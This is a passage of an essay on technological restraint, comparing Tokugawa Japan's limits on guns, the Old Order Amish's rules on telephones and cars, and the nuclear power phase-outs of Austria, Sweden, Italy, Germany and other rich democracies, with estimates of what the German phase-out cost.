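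Howell finds that people regarded village guns as farm tools, which they used to frighten or kill animals but not to fight one another. Legally, a villager's gun belonged to the lord, whose officials kept the register, but the village decided who could use it. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. The village judged him selfish and gave the gun to someone it trusted more.

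The shogunate backed this system with much harsher penalties. In 1610 it threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water, and fear of this punishment kept some villages with hundreds of weapons from using them. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Protesters brought guns to uprisings but fired them only as signals. Lords generally did not shoot either, partly because the shogunate punished those who did, but mostly because they would have lost their authority with the villagers.

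The Amakusa uprising was the main exception, with both sides shooting to kill. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 the new lord it appointed gave the guns back. The shogunate probably would not have tolerated this if it had wanted to abolish guns.

The understanding weakened in the nineteenth century, as landless people and masterless samurai formed armed gangs. Howell finds that from the 1840s villagers came to see their guns clearly as weapons.

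### What the Japanese held back from

The shogunate therefore restricted the use of guns against people much more than gun possession. This policy was deliberate and worked for about two centuries.

Military development also slowed almost to a halt, but it is harder to call this restraint, because a Japanese marksman with no scruples about guns might well have kept the matchlock anyway. According to Perrin, when Dutch traders offered the shogun flintlock pistols, he "was simply not interested". A flintlock fires with a spark from a flint, so it doesn't need the matchlock's burning cord. Romanchev reports that samurai of the 1840s complained that flintlocks often misfired and thought them less accurate, because the blow of the flint spoiled the aim. Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, notes that Japanese gunners prized individual marksmanship, while European armies relied on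 massed fire.

The Japanese also gave up less than the long gap suggests. Romanchev points out that muskets everywhere remained slow to load and inaccurate at a distance until the early nineteenth century. Japan fell badly behind only when Western armies adopted rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and make it fly straighter.

The clearest decision against better weapons came late in the Tokugawa period. Takashima Shuhan, an official in Nagasaki, bought Dutch muskets and cannon, trained about 300 men to use them, and demonstrated the weapons near Edo in 1841, while Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War. The shogunate bought the weapons but imprisoned Takashima in 1842. MLIT's *Takashima-Style Cannon* attributes his imprisonment to his support for Western technology, whereas Romanchev says he was charged with acting without authority.

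### Peace or policy?

Historians disagree about why gunmaking declined. Lupusyonderboy quotes Conrad Totman, who thought guns "went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge, who also thought peace had made them irrelevant. Alexander Astroth argues instead that the shogunate deliberately ended both manufacture and innovation.

Astroth is right that some demand for guns remained. The lord of Sendai, a wealthy northern domain, secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then ran a hidden gun works. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* says the works operated into the nineteenth century. Villagers bought unregistered guns when they could not get licensed ones. The shogunate would also have had little reason to pay idle gunsmiths if nobody else had wanted to hire them.

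The controls were probably not the only cause of Japan's restraint. Smiths in Sakai, another gunmaking town, produced nearly 3,900 guns in 1653, almost half a century after the order of 1607. Output fell most steeply after the later limits on village guns. Those limits can explain why smiths made fewer guns, but not why armies kept the same kind. Some innovation continued, as smiths at Kunitomo, in the Nagahama area, kept making barrels lighter and narrower, but they had no customers who were fighting a war.

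Lack of military demand therefore explains the matchlock's survival better than a decision to renounce guns does. But the shogunate had helped to reduce that demand by keeping the lords' wives and heirs in Edo as hostages, limiting fortifications and punishing private fighting. Villagers who had once needed weapons against raiders could now leave their defence to the domain, and a lord who expected no attack from his neighbours had little reason to buy better guns than theirs.

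Limited foreign contact helped sustain Japan's restraint on guns by making it hard for a discontented lord to buy weapons abroad and by keeping the country out of the wars that drove weapons development in Europe. Ignorance of foreign weapons was a smaller factor, because the Dutch continued to trade with Japan and the shoguns had seen flintlocks.

### Rearmament after 1853

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate's claim to rule rested on its ability to protect the country, so it could no longer treat better guns mainly as a danger to order at home. Its response fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that a foreign threat makes rulers stop blocking new technology.

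The shogunate released Takashima that same year and later made him a military instructor. Hoya reports that in 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 muskets at an armoury in Edo, and that by 1861 it had 8,000. That pace was about nine times the yearly rate of its standing order for most of the eighteenth century, so Japan had not lost the ability to make guns in large numbers.

But the musket was obsolete by then. In one trial that Hoya cites, marksmen firing at a large target 300 yards away hit it with 16% of their shots from muskets and 55% from the new rifles. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma, a powerful southern domain, watched a contest between the two guns. Matchlock experts mostly missed a metal target at 200 yards, and their few hits barely marked it, while an 11-year-old boy with an American rifle sent every bullet halfway through the metal.

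The Japanese turned to imports. According to figures collected by Romanchev, they imported between 517,000 and 607,000 small arms through the main ports from 1863 to 1869, at least two and a half times Japan's entire stock of matchlocks in 1840. *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020) finds that the demand for arms overshadowed every other kind of foreign trade. When a new government later collected about 370,000 guns from the domains, four-fifths were muzzle-loading rifles and only 4% were smoothbore muskets.

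The Japanese used these weapons mainly on one another. The shogunate allowed purchases at the open ports in 1859 and tried too late, in 1863, to regain control of the trade. Domains that had relied on the shogunate to keep the peace now armed themselves for their own protection. In the civil war of 1868–69, Satsuma and its allies overthrew the shogunate, although the Tokugawa side owned more modern guns than they did.

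Military organisation changed more slowly than the weapons. The shogunate turned down Swiss rifles in 1862 because its men lacked the training to use them. Romanchev finds that armies often had more guns than soldiers, because fighting was still the samurai's job. Armies of riflemen threatened to make the samurai unnecessary, and in 1873 the new government introduced general conscription.

### Secure but poor

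Tokugawa Japan was far from rich. Most people farmed, and famines recurred throughout the period. Perrin claimed that the Japanese had shown a no-growth economy to be compatible with "a prosperous and civilized life", but Watt could not see how giving up guns proved this. The country was, however, unusually safe from attack, and the restraint collapsed soon after that safety ended, without any great change in wealth. The case therefore tests the effect of security much more than the effect of wealth.

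The pressure to defect was also low for most of the period. A lord who secretly added a few hundred matchlocks could not have defeated the shogun and the loyal domains, and might have lost his lands if caught. The shogunate could check on the lords through their regular stays in Edo, and guards on the roads searched for guns going into the city and for lords' wives leaving it. Sendai's hidden works show that these checks had gaps, but cheating on that scale did not threaten anyone enough to start an arms race. The outside competitors, the Western powers, were far away, and for a long time their weapons were little better than Japan's.

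The restraint lasted almost 250 years if counted from the order of 1607 to the musket programme of 1855, or about 170 years if counted from the nationwide rules of the 1680s.

Wealth had its clearest effect at the end of the period, when it helped lords rearm. The ten richest domains acquired three-quarters of the imported guns, while small and medium-sized domains got only a few hundred each.

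## The Old Order Amish

The Old Order Amish, who travel by horse and buggy, descend from the Anabaptists, a sixteenth-century Christian movement that baptised only adults. Unlike Tokugawa Japan, which kept most foreigners out, the Amish live among neighbours who use nearly everything they refuse. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the number of horse-and-buggy Amish, including groups stricter and more lenient than the Old Order, at about 421,200 adults and children in June 2026. Almost 60% of them lived in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana.

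### How a district decides

No central authority governs the Amish. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, keeps its own *Ordnung* (German for "order"), a usually unwritten set of rules on dress, leisure and technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, Old Order districts forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, or to take electricity from public power lines.

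In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the historian Steven Nolt finds that the Amish reject few technologies outright. They ask what a device will do to the community, and above all whether it will make members less dependent on one another. They worry that cars let family members lead separate lives. A house connected to the grid can run any appliance, so they think a family that connects has in effect agreed to future appliances in advance. Batteries and propane let them approve one device at a time.

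Many districts also let members use some technology they may not own. A member may hire a driver but not own a car, because someone who has to ask for a ride still depends on other people. The rules are strictest in schools, slightly looser in homes, and loosest in workshops and on distant building sites.

A new device usually arrives before any rule about it. Some members try it, and others watch what happens. Leaders may allow it for a time, or wait to see how it affects another district, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*. The bishop cannot decide alone, but he controls which questions reach a members' meeting, so he can delay a change or let it spread gradually by ignoring it. Every baptised man and woman has one vote, and anyone who wants a change must argue for it.

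Twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services, members hold a council meeting to review the Ordnung and promise again to uphold it. They take communion only when the congregation is "at peace", in the words of Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals*. A serious quarrel over a telephone can therefore delay communion, the most important service of the season, for everyone.

### The telephone

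In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines led to a series of conflicts, and in 1910 the families collectively disconnected their phones. They still found calls useful, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved phones closer to their shops. Nolt reports that some Amish retailers advertise 6:30 to 7:00 a.m. as the best time to call, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone.

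Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landlines yet. Nolt thinks these phones would have spread gradually through much of the Amish world if they had been limited to calls. But they gained cameras, text messaging and, especially after 2007, fast internet access, which the Amish already rejected. Owners also carried them home in the evening. In 2014 an Amish businessman warned young people in Lancaster that people cannot make consistently good choices alone, and that a private device cuts them off from the judgement of others.

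The mobile phone also made the rules harder to enforce. Neighbours can see a car in the yard or a power line to a house, but they cannot see what someone reads on a small screen. Some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania later compromised by accepting a wireless box that connects an ordinary cordless phone to the mobile network, and members who had mobile phones gave them up. The box carries calls but no texts or video, and it is hard to hide.

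In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems describes a similar device, the "black-box phone", from a settlement that sent out about 100 building crews a day. It runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and its makers designed it to be too bulky to carry around. The crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation.

Compliance with district rules is far from complete. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as members adapting tools to their values rather than exploiting loopholes. By contrast, members of the very strict Swartzentruber group in upstate New York will not speak into a phone at all and ask non-Amish neighbours to call for them.

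### From baptism to shunning

The Amish enforce the Ordnung only against people who have promised to keep it. Most make that promise at baptism, between the ages of 18 and 22. Those who leave before baptism face no formal penalty, although they can expect less contact with their families and less help from them.

Peaceful Societies (2005), a website about nonviolent communities, describes what happens when a baptised member breaks a rule. A deacon and a minister visit the offender at home. If the offence is minor and the person is sorry, the matter ends there. For a more serious or public offence, they may ask the offender to confess in front of the congregation. The next step can be a six-week trial ban, during which the offender comes to church but leaves straight afterwards, and everyone else keeps their distance.

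If that fails, the congregation may vote to excommunicate the offender, and shunning usually follows. Its strictness varies, but Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline* explains that members may not accept rides or goods from an excommunicated person or sit with them at meals. The offender can return at any time by confessing and giving up the offence.

Members who fail to shun someone under a ban risk punishment themselves. Around 2003, Erma Troyer, an Amish shopkeeper in Kentucky, refused to take money from Ruth Irene Garrett, who had left the church, but offered her the goods for free. If Troyer had taken the money, she would have had to report the violation to the church, and repeated violations could have led to her own excommunication. Garrett complained to the state's Human Rights Commission.

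An earlier case shows how little a court could do. In 1947 an Ohio man bought a second-hand car to take his seriously ill daughter to medical treatment twice a week. His church shunned him, and he lost the help from neighbours that his farm needed. He sued four church officials and won $5,000, and the judge ordered the shunning to stop. When the officials did not pay, the sheriff auctioned their belongings, but still no one in the community would deal with the man.

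### Who stays

Elizabethtown College reports that 85% or more of Amish children join the church. A study in the journal *Population Studies*, which covered roughly 90% of the Amish, also found that about 85% stay. Cory Anderson, a co-author, told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that only 154 outsiders had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. At those rates, an average couple has about five children who remain Amish as adults. The population grew by 32% between 2017 and 2026 and doubles about every 20 years.

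Strict Amish groups keep more of their children than lenient ones. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that in Ohio in 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver group kept 97%, the Old Order 86% and the more lenient New Order 60%. Associated Press' *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reported a similar gap in 2013, with fewer than 6% leaving the more traditional groups and about half leaving the most progressive. Strictness may not be the whole cause, because the conservative groups also tend to live in more secluded places. Donald Kraybill, who co-wrote the research, thought that leaving was easier for young people from progressive families because their lives already resembled those of people in related churches that allow cars.

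Conservative families also have nine or ten children, nearly twice as many as progressive ones. If both patterns continue, the Amish as a whole will become stricter even if nobody changes their mind about technology.

Retention has also risen in some places. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) uses a 1993 church directory to trace the adult children of families in the Geauga settlement in north-east Ohio.

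| Born | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–47 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–57 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–67 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The youngest group was 25 to 35 years old in 1993, so a few more may have left since. But most people who leave do so as young adults. Another large settlement, Elkhart-LaGrange in Indiana, saw a similar fall, from about 18% to 5%. The Amish therefore kept a larger share of their children during decades when the Americans around them were growing much richer.

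### What the surrounding country supplies

The Amish refuse military service and forbid even self-defence, so they depend on the United States and Canada for protection from attack. The Tokugawa restraint on guns collapsed after an American fleet arrived, but the Amish can rely on others to deal with such threats. They also depend on outsiders for medicine. *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* notes that Amish and similar groups use modern medicine but have no health care providers of their own because they restrict education. Non-Amish people also drive them, employ them and buy their furniture and houses.

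The Amish pay income, sales and property taxes, as well as taxes for public schools, according to Elizabethtown College's *Government*. The main exception is Social Security, the national pension and insurance system, which they reject because they believe the church should care for its own members.

American law has accommodated the Amish in two ways. One is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required school attendance until 16, and it had fined three fathers $5 each for refusing to send their children to school after the eighth grade. An expert on the Amish testified that compulsory high school could ultimately destroy their community. The Court ruled for the fathers, finding that one or two more years of school would make little difference to the state but would gravely endanger the parents' religious practice.

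The Court protected this way of life because it was religious. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Amish would have had no claim to this protection if they had merely rejected modern values, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond. A secular community with the same rules could not have relied on the decision.

The Amish won a second accommodation, an exemption from Social Security, in 1965, according to Money Digest's *Do Amish Pay Taxes?*. It applied to self-employed people who gave up all benefits and whose religious group looked after its dependent members. The Supreme Court refused to extend it in *United States v. Lee* (1982), reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 82-44c* (1982). Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, had not paid the tax for his Amish workers, and the government assessed him more than $27,000. The Court held that people who choose to go into business cannot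 impose their religious limits on laws that bind everyone else in that business. As the law then stood, an Amish farmer who was exempt on his own earnings still had to pay the employer's tax if he hired a neighbour.

### From farms to businesses

Many more Amish have since had to deal with the outside economy. In Geauga, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31% in 1973 to 17% in 1993, while the share working in factories, lumber yards and construction rose to 60%. Factory work had once been grounds for excommunication. Farming's need for land explains much of the change. A farmer there needs 40 to 60 acres, while a wage earner needs only two to four to graze the family's horses.

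Greksa and Korbin write that this shift raised fears about higher incomes, more leisure, daily contact with outsiders and a growing gap between rich and poor members. Judging by retention, these fears did not come true in Geauga. About 15% of farming families had lost at least one child from the church, compared with 13% of families whose fathers worked in factories or lumber yards and 12% of those in construction. These differences are too small to mean much. An earlier study in Lancaster, however, found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times more likely to leave. The contrast could be because farming had long mattered more in Lancaster or because the studies covered different periods.

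The strain is clearer in the rules themselves. Amish business owners argued that phones were becoming essential, especially as competition for customers increased around the 2009 recession. A stallholder at a Philadelphia market, quoted by Peaceful Societies (2017), defended using a phone by saying, "You have to do what you have to do to stay in business." Others accept slower methods, like a furniture maker Ems met who receives customers' emails through a fax machine. An Amish owner can also take on a non-Amish partner with a 51% stake. The company may then operate well outside the Ordnung, but the Amish owner gives up control.

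### Lasting restraint or protected restraint?

The Amish are good evidence that people can keep refusing useful technology for generations while living in a wealthy society. Their ban on owning cars has lasted nearly a century, if not longer. In 1927 a group under Bishop Moses Beachy broke away in Pennsylvania and soon adopted cars and electricity, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*. The Old Order still refuses both car ownership and grid power. Other rules have changed a great deal, and the Amish have kept their way of making decisions and a few central refusals much better than any fixed list of forbidden devices.

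Another explanation is that Amish restraint lasts because outsiders carry some of its burdens and dissenters can leave, and much of this is true. If every American followed Amish rules on schooling and military service, the country would have no new doctors and no army. The Beachy split and the steady loss of people who never join the church have also removed many of those most likely to press for change.

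The protection of a rich country allows the Amish to limit their use of technology, but they keep to those limits because of their upbringing, their baptismal promise and the threat of shunning.

It is harder to judge how freely people stay. Leaving school at 14 or 15 makes life outside more difficult. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, Justice Byron White noted that many Amish children later leave and have to make their way in the wider world, and Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, wanted the court to consider the children's own wishes. High retention may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to leave. Ignorance of the outside world is a weaker explanation, since retention in Geauga rose while more young people were working alongside outsiders.

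The Amish can let members leave without weakening their own restrictions, because the harm they fear from a technology falls mainly on the community that adopts it. A former member who buys a car, for example, does not stop the others from travelling by horse and buggy.

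## Nuclear power in rich democracies

Radiation from a reactor accident can cross borders, so a country that gives up nuclear power still faces some of the danger if its neighbours keep using it, unlike an Amish district that gives up cars. Several rich democracies have nevertheless given it up. Some banned it, often after a referendum. In the United States, regulation, cost and delay stopped most new construction without a national ban. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many of the countries that turned away from nuclear power have reconsidered.

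### Votes in Austria, Sweden and Italy

Austria had already finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when it asked voters in November 1978 whether to switch it on. They refused by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Fear of radiation was probably not the only motive, since Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. The result has stood for 48 years. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended most talk of repeal, and in 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution.

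In a March 1980 referendum, Swedish voters chose among three plans for phasing out nuclear power, with no option to keep it permanently. The plan to close every reactor within ten years won 38.7%, while the two slower plans won a combined 58%. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date, so the promised restraint required little sacrifice until that date approached. Sweden went from six working reactors to twelve, and by 2010 it had closed only two. That year parliament voted 174 to 172 to let new reactors replace old ones, and it later removed the limit on their number, effective in 2024.

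Italy voted on nuclear power in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. The anti-nuclear side won 70–80% on each of three technical questions, according to AI Impacts, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 put the cost of this decision at more than €50 billion and began planning new reactors. In June 2011, three months after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

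### Germany's long exit

Germany's phase-out took 23 years from the first agreement to the last closure, and the government abandoned it for a few months during that time. It had its origins in earlier protests. In 1975, 28,000 protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, and stopped construction, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about 200,000 people demonstrated in Hannover and Bonn. The anti-nuclear movement helped to create the Green Party in 1980. Chernobyl turned most Germans against nuclear power, and no new commercial plant opened after 1989.

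Germany's Greens entered national government in 1998 as junior partners of the Social Democrats. In 2000 the coalition reached a deal with the big utilities. The resulting 2002 law banned new plants and limited existing ones to an average life of about 32 years. Each plant could produce only a fixed amount of additional electricity, so there was no exact closing date, but the last one would have shut in about 2022. Angela Merkel, then leader of the conservative opposition, promised to revoke the deal. In 2010, as chancellor, she extended the life of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by fourteen.

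Within four days of the Fukushima accident on 11 March 2011, Merkel's government suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes and ordered the seven oldest reactors to stop for three months. The conservatives were also fighting an election in Baden-Württemberg, a rich state they had governed for 58 years. They lost on 27 March, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. In June, more than 80% of members of the national parliament voted to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The accident had made the danger of German reactors much harder for politicians to dismiss, although the reactors were no more dangerous than before.

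Three reactors were still running in 2022 when Russia cut off most of Germany's gas. The government commissioned a stress test of the power grid, which found that running the reactors a little longer could help that winter. The Free Democrats, the smallest party in the coalition, wanted a longer extension, but the Greens resisted. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering that the reactors run until 15 April 2023 and no later.

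The reactors could have relieved the gas shortage only slightly, because Germans used most of their gas for heating and industry. The operators did not want to continue. *Q&A* (Appunn, 2023) explains that they had too little fuel left, had reassigned staff and ended contracts with suppliers, and held licences that were about to expire. The public had turned against the phase-out, and about two-thirds of Germans opposed the closures shortly before they happened. The phase-out went ahead because everyone who would have had to keep the plants open had spent a decade preparing to close them.

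### The American slowdown

American opponents of nuclear power won local fights from the early 1960s but never won a national ban. According to AI Impacts, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Only two reactors begun after 1978 have been finished, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and both begun in 2013.

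It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. AI Impacts cannot tell whether activists used regulation to stop the industry or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts favours the second kind of explanation. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), he points out that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and are not held to account for blocking something good.

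Besides regulation, weaker demand and high interest rates also slowed nuclear construction. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt nuclear plants because they spend most of their money before selling any power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that utilities have become averse to huge bets on projects that could fail and leave their customers with the bill. Part of the American slowdown was therefore ordinary commercial caution. The slowdown lasted partly because firms build better and at lower cost with practice, and American firms had stopped building. Korzekwa finds that costs in both France and the United States fell with experience until about 1970 and then rose, but much more gradually in France.

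### What restraint cost

The best-known estimate for Germany comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would have generated if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, then estimated how much more air pollution people breathed and how many deaths it caused.

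According to figures AI Impacts takes from one study, closing about half of Germany's nuclear capacity added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of running the power system, did $1.8 billion of climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. It also avoided $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk. The first version of the study, from 2019, put the total loss at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of it from the deaths. The version published in 2022 gave a range of €3–8 billion.

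One objection is that the European Union's cap on carbon emissions would offset most of the climate harm. Power plants need permits for their emissions, and the total is capped. Appunn cites research showing that extra emissions in Germany would therefore lead to lower emissions elsewhere and a slightly higher permit price. If the cap works this way, some of the deaths might be offset too, provided other countries cut their emissions by burning less coal, but most of the harm from soot and sulphur would still fall on people near the German plants.

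Supporters of the policy also argue that the study leaves out the phase-out's main benefit. Rainer Baake, who helped write the first phase-out law, told Clean Energy Wire that the government created a law subsidising renewable power alongside it, and that two decades later renewables generated much more electricity than the reactors had in 2000. This is a good defence of the deal as a whole, but it does little to justify closing working reactors in 2011, when the subsidies already existed and Germany could have used the new wind and solar power to replace coal instead.

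The remaining objection is that nobody knows the true risk of a major accident. If one would cost $200 billion, roughly what Japan's government estimated for Fukushima in 2016, the closures would have to prevent one about every 17 years to justify a loss of $12 billion a year. At the bottom of the later range, they would have to prevent one about every 60 years. West Germany had run power reactors since 1961 without a major accident, so the closures probably did more harm than good by this measure. Someone who thinks the financial cost understates the harm of making a region uninhabitable could still disagree.

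AI Impacts' estimate for the United States depends much more on its assumptions. The estimate is for moving a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. If American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are a quarter of their own, nuclear power might be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and save $16 billion a year. At 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and almost none for nuclear power, the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. If the new reactors replaced gas instead, they would save almost no money and only about 2,000 lives a year.

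Coal supplied only a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so the higher figure requires replacing every coal plant. The death rate is probably also too high for modern American plants, many of which have filters. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) attributed about 1,600 deaths among Americans aged 65 and over to pollution from coal plants in 2020, when those plants generated nearly 800 terawatt-hours. For the years before 2007, they estimated more than 43,000 deaths a year. The American slowdown may therefore have caused many more deaths in past decades than it does now.

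### Second thoughts

In March 2023 AI Impacts listed Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan among the places phasing out nuclear power. Politicians or voters in all four have since challenged the policy.

| Place | Earlier decision | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A 2003 law to close every reactor by 2025 | Parliament repealed the law in May 2025, by 102 votes to 8 |
| Taiwan | A policy of ending nuclear power by 2025; the last reactor closed that May | In August 2025, 74% voted to restart the last plant, but too few people took part for the result to count |
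| Italy | Referendums of 1987 and 2011 | The cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow new reactors |
| Denmark | A 1985 vote in parliament to leave nuclear power out of energy plans | The government began to study small reactors in 2025 |
| Switzerland | A 2017 referendum that banned new plants | Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban; the public votes in February 2027 |
| Spain | A 2019 plan to close every reactor by 2035 | Parties that favour nuclear power won the election of November 2026 |
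| Germany | The 2011 phase-out law | The chancellor called it a mistake in 2026 but ruled out a return |

Fear of energy shortages best explains the timing. In March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, a Belgian government that included the Greens decided to keep two reactors running for another ten years. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". According to *EU chief* (Crellin, 2026), she thought the war in Iran had exposed the mistake by showing how much Europe depends on imported fossil fuels.

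The Swiss worry about winter, when they import electricity. Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) puts the shortfall in the winter of 2025–26 at about 6.8 terawatt-hours, a fifth of winter consumption. Opponents of new plants, who argue that money spent on reactors would not be available for renewable energy, gathered more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum. The vote is set for 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

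Climate policy strengthened the case for nuclear power but does not explain why so many governments moved toward it after 2022. People had known for decades that reactors emit little carbon, and Germany and Belgium both kept their phase-outs after signing the Paris climate agreement. Industrial rivalry was another motive. Von der Leyen spoke of a nuclear "tech race", according to Nuclear News' *von der Leyen shares regrets, growth plans at European nuclear summit* (2026), and German critics of the phase-out complain that expensive power makes factories uncompetitive.

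Some of the change followed elections. Right-wing parties usually support nuclear power more than their opponents do, and they won office in Sweden, Italy and Belgium. According to Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), the election in Spain "by no means hinged on energy".

In the United States, AI has become an important source of demand for nuclear power. Technology companies are willing to sign long contracts for steady power for their data centres, and oEnergetice.cz's *Is It Possible to Restart at Least Some Reactors in Germany?* describes three advanced projects to restart American plants that had closed because they lost money. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that governments are lowering nuclear safety thresholds for the sake of an AI arms race. Building new reactors would be harder than restarting old ones. The Capitol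 Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* notes that some planned designs need fuel that American firms do not yet make commercially, and that people living near proposed data centres are already resisting them.

### Laws, dismantled plants and imported power

A ban on nuclear power is easy to enforce without spies or special inspections, because nobody can build a reactor in secret and sell its electricity. A ban's survival depended on whether a later government could change the law and, if it did, whether any usable reactors remained.

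German courts made the nuclear phase-out more expensive but did not stop it. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the 2011 law but ruled that the state owed the utilities some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion. The settlement removed much of the companies' reason to fight the phase-out. They had also made new plans based on renewable power, and reopening the decision would have put those plans at risk.

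Dismantling then made Germany's phase-out expensive to reverse, which a law could not do. Japan left many of its reactors intact when it stopped them after Fukushima, and it began restarting them in 2015. In Germany, workers removed the fuel from the last reactors and began taking them apart. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that a restart would now require rebuilding large sections of the plants. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out "irreversible" in March 2026 and said he regretted it, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree* (2026).

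Advocates of nuclear power dispute that it is too late to restart Germany's reactors. The industry association Kerntechnik Deutschland thinks up to six could run again, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*. A study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the campaign group Nuklearia puts the figure at 14, and former plant managers cited it in a letter to Merz in June 2026. But the managers admit that the current owners have no interest in restarting the reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The managers and the far-right AfD want dismantling to stop, because each month of work makes a restart more expensive.

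Lost skills have a similar effect, although a country can hire foreign engineers. The former managers argue that Germany still has people who know its reactors, partly because plants of German or similar design operate abroad. They want to restart Germany's old plants soon, in part to preserve this knowledge.

Restraint was easier because countries could buy electricity from neighbours that kept their reactors. Italy has long bought power from France and Switzerland, and Denmark from Sweden. Germany was mostly a net exporter before 2023 and has been a net importer since. Critics call it hypocritical to refuse reactors at home while buying nuclear power from France, but France also relied on German electricity in 2022, when many of its own reactors were out of service. Because of this trade, a country that gave up nuclear power faced higher bills rather than blackouts, and the rivals that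 sold it electricity did not gain the power to threaten it.

### Rich and secure countries on both sides

France was as rich and secure as its neighbours, but after the 1973 oil crisis its government launched a huge reactor programme without a public or parliamentary debate. These reactors now supply about 70% of the country's electricity. In a 1986 comparison of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that the success of anti-nuclear movements depended on how open each country's political system was to them. French protesters had fewer ways to stop reactors than West German protesters, whose elections gave seats in parliament to any party with 5% of the vote and whose courts and state governments could hold up a project for years. Even France passed a law in 2015 to cut the nuclear share of its electricity to half by 2025, but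 the government soon decided that this would endanger the power supply.

Poorer and less secure countries have more often decided they needed the power. South Korea began building its first reactor in the early 1970s, when it was still poor and North Korea was a constant threat. Armenia closed its only nuclear plant after an earthquake in 1988. Its neighbours Azerbaijan and Turkey then closed their borders, and after several winters of severe power cuts, Armenia restarted one of the plant's two reactors in 1995. Ukraine, where the Chernobyl accident happened, still gets much of its electricity from nuclear power.

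Taiwan is the main exception. It imports nearly all its fuel and faces the threat of a Chinese blockade, yet it closed its last reactor in 2025. An insecure society can therefore still practice restraint, but a vote three months later suggests that many Taiwanese had come to think the risk of going without nuclear power was too great.

Wealth probably helped by making the cost easy to bear. AI Impacts reports $3.4 billion a year in higher running costs and climate damage for Germany, which is about $40 per resident, or less than 0.1% of national income. The full $12 billion was still only about 0.3%. Although these sums are large for a government, they are small for each household, and voters could hardly notice them until energy prices rose in 2022. The pressure to abandon restraint was therefore low for most of the period, despite the large total value of the technology.

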